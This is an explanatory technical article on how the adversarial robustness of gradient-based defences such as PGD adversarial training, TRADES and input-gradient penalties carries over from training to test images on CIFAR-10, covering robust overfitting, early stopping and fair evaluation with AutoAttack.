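# How the robustness of gradient-based defences carries over from training to test data on CIFAR-10

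## Attacks, defences and the two accuracies

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify an input correctly after someone has altered it slightly to cause a mistake. Robust generalisation is the extent to which that ability carries over from a network's training images to new ones. A network may resist attack on most of its training images but on far fewer new ones. Researchers have studied this problem largely on one small data set, CIFAR-10, and largely with defences that use gradients, the derivatives that measure how a network's error changes when the image changes slightly. The best known of these defences is adversarial training, in which the network trains on images attacked afresh at each step. Other defences add a gradient penalty, a term in the training loss that increases with the size of the gradient with respect to the image.

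### CIFAR-10 and the perturbation budget

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The standard split uses 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the network's input is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

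An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the classifier choose the wrong class, although a person would still recognise the object. The perturbation budget defines how large the change can be. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in the image, each by up to 8 of the 255 levels. (Some papers use 0.031 instead, which is about 7.9 levels.) In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use budgets of this kind because the true label should stay the same everywhere within them. They note that resistance to such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since an attacker outside the laboratory could also rotate an image or shift its colours. In the standard setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights.

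Eight levels is only about 3% of the range, but small changes to many values add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\varepsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why training on noisy images helps little. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images, and a network trained with random noise misclassified 86.2%. Training on attacked images reduced this to 17.9%, though only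 against the same simple attack.

### FGSM and PGD

That simple attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ of true class $y$; the loss is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and takes one step of the full budget:

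$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If a green value in a photograph of a frog is 120 and the derivative of the loss with respect to it is +0.003, the attack raises the value to 128, because the derivative is positive. The attack uses only the sign of the derivative, so a derivative of −0.0001 would lower the value by the same amount, to 112. If the derivative were exactly zero, the value would stay at 120. Zero derivatives are one cause of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust only because its gradients no longer guide the attack. A value of 250 could rise only to 255, because attacked images must remain valid images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the clipping that ensures this.

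One full-sized step is a good choice if the loss keeps rising in a straight line across the whole budget. In a deep network it often does not, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the design goal of FGSM was speed rather than the best possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

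$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one. For CIFAR-10, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 7 steps of 2 levels each in training, from a random starting point within the budget of 8. The frog's green value may then lie anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125, a positive gradient takes it to 127. A second positive gradient would take it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 128. By the third step the other 3,071 values have moved too, and the gradient at this value may have changed sign, in which case the attack lowers it to 126.

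PGD could stop at a poor local maximum of the loss. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This was a reasonable inference for the networks they examined. Later attacks have improved on PGD modestly on networks of that type and greatly on some others.

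### Adversarial training and TRADES

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's task, to find the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that does most damage to the current network. The outer minimum is the trainer's task, to find weights for which even that damage is small. One training step runs as follows:

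1. The training program draws a small batch of training images, say 128, with their labels.
2. It adds a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
3. Holding the weights fixed, it runs PGD on each image, 7 steps in the original recipe for CIFAR-10.
4. It computes the loss of the network on the attacked images, using the true labels.
5. It computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to lower it.

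The program then discards the attacked images. The next time it uses the same photograph, the weights have changed and the attack starts from a new random point. Each of the 7 attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Step 5 treats the perturbation as a constant, even though the best perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions when the inner maximum is exact, but neither condition holds for a real network attacked with 7 steps. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on the observation that the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily. They also found that training succeeded only with a strong attack and a large network. With the larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM images fitted those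 images but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning every image to a single class.

The expectation in the formula is over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution from which images are drawn. Nobody can compute it, so training uses the average over the 50,000 training images instead. A steady fall in the training loss shows that the optimiser is solving this substitute problem, but it does not show how well the solution works on other images.

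TRADES is the best known variant of adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a split of the robust error into natural error (images that the network gets wrong without any attack) and boundary error (images that it gets right, but that lie so near the border between two classes that an allowed change carries them across). Their loss has a term for each:

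$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean one, so the attack does not use the true label. This comparison is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network of moderate size, accuracy on attacked test images rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and accuracy on clean ones fell from 87.0% to 81.7%.

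### Robust accuracy, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network $f$ classifies correctly. Robust accuracy on a set $S$ of images is the share that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

$$A_{\text{rob}}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big]$$

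Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so this count gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. With the same weights, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a test accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack and the budget are reported with it.

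AutoAttack is the field's attempt at a common yardstick. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many inflated claims on hand-tuned PGD, in particular on its fixed step size and on its usual loss, the cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. Their remedy combines four attacks with fixed settings:

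- a version of PGD that begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far;
- the same algorithm with another loss, one that does not change when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and needs no gradients.

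AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence that passes it can still fail against an attack designed specifically against that defence.

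RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, with a library of the ranked networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, but criticises it for listing no ordinary networks for comparison. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that tend to obstruct attacks without adding robustness: networks whose gradients with respect to the image are zero, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for every input. They mark entries that used extra training data, and if an outside attack lowers a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, they list that figure too. Every accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is measured on test images, so the leaderboard does not show how robust a network is on its training images.

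### The robust generalisation gap

That second number is half of the quantity in question here. The robust generalisation gap is

$$G = A_{\text{rob}}(S_{\text{train}}) - A_{\text{rob}}(S_{\text{test}})$$

with the same network, budget and attack on both sides. If a researcher used PGD on the training images and AutoAttack on the test images, the difference in strength between the attacks would enter the gap. Even with one attack throughout, each term is an upper bound, and the difference between two upper bounds may lie above or below the true gap. The stage of training matters as well, because in robust overfitting the robust accuracy goes on rising on training images while it falls on test images.

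An invented pair of defences shows why one accuracy cannot stand in for the other.

| | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 75% | 52% | 23 points |
| Defence B | 90% | 51% | 39 points |

Defence B's robust accuracy is 15 points higher than defence A's on the training images (7,500 more images) but one point lower on the test images (100 fewer). Judged on the training images alone, B would look like a large improvement. Robust test error equals robust training error plus the gap between the two, which gives 25 + 23 = 48% for A and 10 + 39 = 49% for B. B's gap is 16 points larger, which more than cancels its 15-point advantage in training error. The one-point difference on the test images may be chance, since a robust accuracy near 50% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point.

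A small gap does not by itself make a defence good. A third defence with a robust accuracy of 40% on both sets would have a gap of zero but would be worse than A or B on every image set that matters. The gap is useful for diagnosis because it distinguishes a network that never learned to resist the attack from one that learned to resist it only on its training images.

### Robust, non-robust and noise features

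Explanations of the gap often turn on what a network picks up from its training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied much of the vocabulary. For them a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and with $f$ scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average over the distribution. It is robust if the average remains positive after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget for each image:

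$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

The dark hull of a ship against bright water is a robust feature. If the hull is 90 brightness levels darker than the water, an attacker who brightens the hull by 8 levels and darkens the water by 8 leaves a contrast of 74, and the network can still detect the ship.

A non-robust feature predicts the class on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it within the budget. For example, photographs of frogs might tend to contain a faint ripple in which neighbouring pixels are alternately 3 levels above and 3 levels below their surroundings. People would not notice the ripple, but a network could use it to recognise frogs in new images. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can turn +3 into −5 and −3 into +5, which reverses the ripple and makes it evidence against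 a frog.

Noise features fit neither definition because they are not useful over the distribution. For example, one training photograph of a truck might have a bright speck in one corner, 60 levels above the sky around it, that no other truck has. A network can fit that photograph by associating the speck with the class "truck". The attack's budget is too small to erase the speck, so the network may classify the photograph correctly even under attack. Memorising the speck therefore raises robust accuracy on the training images but not on the test images.

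To show that robust features can be isolated in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust dataset" from CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until both images produced nearly the same activations in the network's last layer before the output. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The adjusted images should contain the features that the robust network uses and little else that predicts the class. An ordinary network trained on them, without any attacks, reached good standard accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they built the dataset with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on it again had good standard accuracy but almost no robustness.

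In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough for classification. They perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. A new network trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify new images.

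Not every adversarial example exploits non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that they all do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the rest "adversarial bugs". These are perturbations that exploit a blind spot in a particular set of weights and do not directly use any predictive pattern in the data.

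## How the gap opens during training

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported an early and clear measurement of the gap. They used adversarial training with PGD to train one network on CIFAR-10 and another on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. During training, they tracked the error on attacked training images, attacked test images and unaltered test images.

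On MNIST, the robust errors on the training and test images stayed close together, and the network ended with about 90% robust accuracy on the test images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network (a standard deep image classifier with extra channels in each layer) learned to classify almost every attacked training image correctly but only 47% of the attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points. Even so, 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time.

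The same network classified about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly. (The paper gives 87% as the standard test error, but this must be a slip for accuracy, because Schmidt and colleagues cite it as evidence that the network generalises well without an attacker.) Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between unaltered training and test images was at most about 13 points, and most of the 50-point gap appeared only under attack. The network fitted the attacked training images, so neither its size nor the optimiser can explain the failure on attacked test images. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robust training, and supported this with theorems about sample size.

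### Robust overfitting, epoch by epoch

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that the outcome depends heavily on when training stops. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, training a wide residual network for 200 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training images, or about 391 steps with batches of 128. The learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. In both training and testing, the attack took 10 PGD steps of 2/255 each within the usual budget of 8/255.

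Nothing looked unusual for the first 100 epochs. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the robust test error fell sharply and soon reached its lowest value, 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, although the robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. Since the test error rose by 8.2 points while the training error fell, the robust generalisation gap must have widened by more than 8.2 points in the second half of training.

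The usual measures of progress did not reveal this. The training loss kept improving, and the error on unaltered test images fell from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. In ordinary training, the choice of checkpoint hardly matters. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network trained without attacks whose test error was 3.20% at its best checkpoint and 3.44% at its last. Training for as long as possible, a habit researchers carried over from ordinary training, did far more harm in adversarial training.

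Rice and colleagues' run ended with a robust accuracy of 48.6%, close to the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported, so the earlier figure probably includes some robust overfitting too. Stopping at the best checkpoint narrows the gap because the robust test error is lower there than at the end of training and the robust training error is higher. Only the lower test error is an improvement. The best checkpoint still failed on 43.2% of the attacked test images, so robust overfitting accounts for only 8.2 of the 51.4 points of robust test error at the end of training.

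### Other norms, data sets and schedules

Rice and colleagues also found this rise under an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes instead of each change separately. Their budget was 128/255, so an attacker who spread it evenly over all 3,072 values could move each by only about 2.3 levels. The robust test error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%, a smaller increase than under the L-infinity budget.

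The training experiments also used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (images the same size as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The percentages below are test errors. The best checkpoint is the network with the lowest robust error, and its standard error comes from that same network.

| Data set and budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, last | Standard error, best | Standard error, last |
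|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

The ImageNet row needs some caution because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of training one from the start, and its robust error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs. The direction of the change is still clear, and on ImageNet the accuracy on unaltered images also fell.

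On CIFAR-10 the trouble began just after the learning rate fell, which made the sudden drop an obvious suspect. Rice and colleagues therefore tried four smoother schedules with a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18:

- a reduction of 0.01 every 50 epochs, from 0.1 down to 0.01, over 500 epochs;
- a straight-line decline from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150;
- a cosine curve from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs;
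- a cycle that rises from 0 to 0.2 during the first two fifths of training and then returns to 0.

All four alternative learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves than the sudden drop, but they still led to robust overfitting, and none had as good a best checkpoint. Robust overfitting also occurred on SVHN without a sudden drop. Training there began at a learning rate of 0.01, and the robust test error started to rise before the schedule had lowered the rate. Rice and colleagues concluded that the starting rate on SVHN was already below the level at which robust overfitting sets in.

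Tuning the sudden drop in learning rate did little to help. With the standard settings, the smaller network's best robust test error was 46.7%. Moving the drop to an earlier epoch, between 60 and 90, gave 46.9% to 47.4%. Starting at a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1 gave 51.0%. Dropping to 0.006 instead of 0.01 gave 46.0%, the lowest value found, which is an improvement of 70 test images. Robust overfitting followed in every case.

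Doubling the width of the wide residual network lowered its robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the last. The wider network's error still rose by 7 points between the two checkpoints, but it was lower than the original network's at both. These experiments therefore do not support the explanation that the gap opens because the network is too large for 50,000 images.

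Networks trained with FGSM also worsened slowly, with robust test error rising from a best of 53.7% to 59.8% at the end of training. Rice and colleagues had to shorten the attack's step from 10 levels to 7 to avoid catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness. They distinguish this from robust overfitting because a multi-step attack on the training images reveals only catastrophic overfitting. A network with robust overfitting still resists the attack on those images.

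### How the choice of checkpoint distorted comparisons

These curves changed how several years of results are interpreted. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust test error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. This looks 8 points better than the 51.4% error of plain adversarial training at the end of its run, and researchers generally credited the improvement to the new loss.

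The published code for TRADES stopped training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the learning rate first dropped and close to when robust test error is lowest. Rice and colleagues ran the same code to completion on Mądry and colleagues' schedule, and robust test error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. They then used the best checkpoint for plain adversarial training too. With the architecture and the 20-step attack matched to the TRADES experiment, its robust test error was 42.3%, about one point lower than the published figure for TRADES.

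For both TRADES and plain adversarial training, the choice of checkpoint changed the robust error by roughly 6 to 8 points, while the choice between the two methods changed it by only one or two. On unaltered images, the best TRADES checkpoint had an error of 15.9%, compared with 13.9% for plain adversarial training.

The choice of attack affected the measured error about as much as the choice of method. Rice and colleagues found their own version of PGD slightly stronger than the one in the TRADES code. Under their version, the error of the same early-stopped network rose from 42.3% to 43.2%, and that of TRADES rose to 45.0%. If two methods were about a percentage point apart, testing one with the weaker attack and the other with the stronger one could have reversed their ranking.

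A short schedule can also end before robust overfitting appears. Rice and colleagues used TRADES to train two networks on two schedules, and robust test error clearly rose towards the end in three of the four combinations. The exception was the smaller network on the original TRADES schedule, which ends after 100 epochs. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity and to the short schedule, which in effect stops training early. A flat robust test error curve over 100 epochs is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents robust overfitting.

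Rice and colleagues concluded from these results that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent algorithmic improvements on PGD-based adversarial training. Their evidence is most direct for TRADES, which they reran. For the other methods they name, the argument rests mainly on comparing the early-stopped baseline with published results. The results removed the evidence that the newer losses bring a large improvement, though a newer loss could still add something when every method is stopped at its best checkpoint.

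Besides checkpoints, basic training settings were another uncontrolled difference between published defences. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared these settings and found them highly inconsistent, even for identical architectures. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was 0.0002 in TRADES and 0.0005 in the work of Rice and colleagues. TRADES started its attacks from small Gaussian noise, while Rice and colleagues started theirs from a uniformly random point in the budget. They also normalised the network's internal activations differently while generating attacks. *Bag of Tricks* concludes that such settings can affect robust accuracy enough to override the gains from the methods themselves.

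### Early stopping and the held-out images

Early stopping is an old remedy for overfitting. The training program saves checkpoints, measures the error of each one on held-out images, and keeps the one with the lowest error. In adversarial training the relevant measure is robust error, because the error on unaltered images may still be falling long after robust overfitting has begun.

If a researcher uses the test images to choose a checkpoint, the reported error will be too low. Suppose ten successive checkpoints all have a true robust error of 45%, and their measured errors scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The lowest measured error will on average be about 44.4%, so the researcher will report an improvement of about 0.6 points that will not recur on new images. Testing every epoch gives more chances of a lucky result than testing only the final network.

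Rice and colleagues measured this bias for the smaller network. They set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation set, trained on the rest and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on that set. This checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test images. The checkpoint chosen using the test images had 46.7%, so the bias was about 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images.

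That is much too small to explain the rise of several points towards the end of training. It also suggests that the early-stopped results are mostly genuine, although the check covers only one network and training method. A robust error near 47% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points. The sample is large enough to find a minimum when the error later rises by much more than that, but too small to show which of two methods is better when they differ by half a point.

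Rice and colleagues trained to the end with penalties on the size of the weights or with data augmentation, but neither matched early stopping. At the penalty strengths that worked best, the robust test error was 53.0% with a penalty on absolute values and 55.2% with one on squares. Augmentation did better than either penalty. Very strong penalties eliminated the gap between the training and test curves, but only because the network became worse on both sets of images.

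### Larger budgets and newer optimisers

The size of the budget also affects how far robust accuracy falls. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. They lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, as Rice and colleagues had done. The late decline in robust test accuracy was slight at 2/255 and grew with the budget. At 8/255 the best checkpoint came at epoch 108, soon after the first drop in the learning rate, and robust test accuracy fell from 47.8% there to 42.5% at the end of training.

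Above 8/255 the trend seems to reverse. Wei and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255 and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255, so the drop shrinks from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 4.6 and then 3.2. They take this as a sign that robust overfitting becomes milder, and explain both the increase and the reversal by features that several classes share. But a network with a robust accuracy of 31% also has fewer points to lose. As a share of the best robust accuracy, the drops are nearly constant, at about 11%, 12% and 10%. The reversal therefore depends largely on measuring the drop in points, though the increase up to 8/255 is visible in their curves.

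*Does Order Matter* (2026) describes low robust training error combined with high robust test error as a persistent challenge. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested whether Muon, a newer algorithm for updating the weights, would help. It measured union robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when the attacker may choose among several norms. On CIFAR-10, Muon reached about 40% to 44% by epochs 10 to 15, when SGD, the standard algorithm, was still at 25% to 35%. Muon speeds up early training but does not by itself prevent the later decline, since in several of its runs the last checkpoint was much worse than the best one.

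### What a fair comparison reports

A fair comparison of two defences starts with each one's accuracy on unaltered test images and its robust accuracy on the training and test images, measured with the same attack and settings. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, computes the gap between training and test robust accuracy with a 10-step PGD attack on both sets, and also tests the defence against AutoAttack.

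Researchers should report each result for both the best and the last checkpoint. The best checkpoint shows what a method can achieve if training stops at the right time, and the difference between the two shows how much the result depends on stopping then. A method that only prevents the late decline will improve the last checkpoint but not the best one. This is useful, but early stopping achieves much the same without extra computation. To avoid overstating either method's robustness, researchers should choose the best checkpoint on held-out images and use the test images only once, at the end.

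Several training runs with different random seeds are also necessary. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting points of the attacks, so runs that differ only in the seed end with different robust accuracies. The margins that Rice and colleagues report for their final errors, such as 0.41 points on CIFAR-10, are standard deviations over the last five epochs of a run. The networks at those epochs have nearly the same weights, so the margins do not measure the variation between seeds.

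Even with many seeds, the test set has only 10,000 images. If a network's robust accuracy is $p$, the standard error of the measured value on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p$ near 50% this is the half point mentioned earlier, so a 95% confidence interval extends about one point either way.

Two networks can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images, because only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the difference. If there are $m$ of these, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{m}$ images. The 1.1-point difference between early-stopped adversarial training and the published TRADES result corresponds to 110 images. If the networks disagreed on 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 32 images, and a difference of 110 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If they disagreed on 3,000, the standard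 error would be about 55 images, and the same difference would be only just significant. Others can make this calculation if researchers publish the result for each image, not only the total.

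## Telling a failure to generalise from a weak attack

A defence can do badly on attacked test images for two reasons. The network may have learned to resist attack only on its training images, or it may never have been robust and only looked robust because its developers tested it with a weak attack. More training images might help in the first case, but they do not help in the second.

### A two-by-two check

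Four measurements on one trained network can distinguish poor generalisation from a weak attack: robust accuracy on training images and on test images, each under a weak attack and under a strong one. The weak attack is usually the one the developers used during training, such as FGSM or a few steps of PGD. The strong attack should combine AutoAttack with an attack designed for the specific defence.

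| Network | Training images, weak attack | Training images, strong attack | Test images, weak attack | Test images, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises well | 72 | 70 | 68 | 65 |
| Fails to generalise | 92 | 89 | 53 | 49 |
| Resists only the weak attack | 90 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Has both problems | 91 | 70 | 60 | 38 |
| Never fitted the training images | 41 | 38 | 39 | 35 |

The network that fails to generalise loses 40 points between training and test images under the strong attack, but only 3 or 4 points when the strong attack replaces the weak one. The network that resists only the weak attack falls from 90% to 4% on the training images when the attack changes, so unfamiliar images cannot be the cause. Its gap between training and test images under the strong attack is 1 point, the smallest in the table, because its accuracy on the training images is already so low. A network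 that never fitted the training images also has a small gap, and its developers should check its size, optimiser or penalty before they collect more data.

AutoAttack is slow, but 1,000 randomly chosen training images are enough here, because the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points and the patterns differ by tens of points. The training and test images need to be processed the same way, without random cropping or flipping. The check can reveal a weak attack, but it cannot prove that the strong attack is strong enough, because every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

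### From the worst perturbation to a gradient penalty

Gradient penalties need this check more than most defences because they shrink the gradients that most attacks rely on. A small gradient may mean that no small change to the image does much harm, or only that the gradient no longer helps the attack find a change that does.

The penalty follows from a straight-line approximation of the loss. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry $g_i$ for each of the 3,072 values. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

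$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

As with the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker does best to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$, so each term contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$. The largest possible increase in the loss is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

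The perturbation that achieves this is the FGSM step. To first order, then, a trainer can replace the attack in adversarial training with a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute values:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta, x_j, y_j) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_j, y_j)\big\|_1\Big]$$

Setting $\lambda = \varepsilon$ matches the budget. For an L2 budget the same reasoning gives the L2 norm.

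Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the derivatives have an average size of 0.01. With a budget of 8/255, the loss can rise by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the network gives the true class a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.105. The attack raises the loss to about 1.07, which lowers the probability to 34%. If the penalty makes the derivatives ten times smaller, the same attack lowers the probability only to about 82%.

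*Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) penalises the squared norm of the loss's input gradient, $g$. It replaces the attacker's fixed budget with a penalty that grows with the square of the perturbation's size. Ignoring any curvature of the loss, the attacker's net gain from a perturbation of size $r$ is $r\|g\|_1 - r^2/(2c)$. This is largest at $r = c\|g\|_1$, where it equals $\tfrac{c}{2}\|g\|_1^2$. Because the attacker has no sharp limit, the defence depends less on one chosen budget.

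Changing the weights to reduce the penalty usually requires differentiating twice, because the penalty depends on a gradient. Finlay and Oberman avoid this by comparing the loss at the image with the loss a short step away in the attack direction. This needs only two ordinary backward passes, and on CIFAR-10 networks it was about 50% faster than differentiating twice.

### Where the penalty acts

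The straight-line approximation has an error, and the penalty does not control it directly. If $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the straight line within the budget, then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \le L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 + \omega(\varepsilon)$$

An image is safe if the right-hand side is still below the loss at which the classifier starts to make mistakes. Finlay and Oberman conclude that a network needs a low loss on the image, a small gradient there, and a loss surface that stays close to its linear approximation. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. The scores of such a network are made up of linear pieces that meet at creases. The loss can be almost flat around a training image and steep beyond a crease two brightness levels away.

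The comparison step also reduces curvature a little, since it uses the loss at a point away from the image. But the step is very short. Finlay and Oberman set its length to 0.01 and, for the L1 penalty, spread it evenly over all 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, each value moves by $0.01/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.05 brightness levels, while the attacker may move it by 8 levels.

If the gradient's norm changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, then its value at a point $x'$ with the same label as the training image $x_j$ is at most $\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_j, y)\|_1 + C\,\|x'-x_j\|$. Within the budget around $x_j$, the distance is small and the bound may be useful. But a test photograph of a frog usually differs from a training photograph of a frog by far more than 8 levels at many pixels, which makes the bound almost useless there. The training objective places no other constraint on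 the test photograph. Adversarial training has the same limitation, since it searches the whole budget around each training image but nothing beyond it. Both methods can therefore have a robust generalisation gap.

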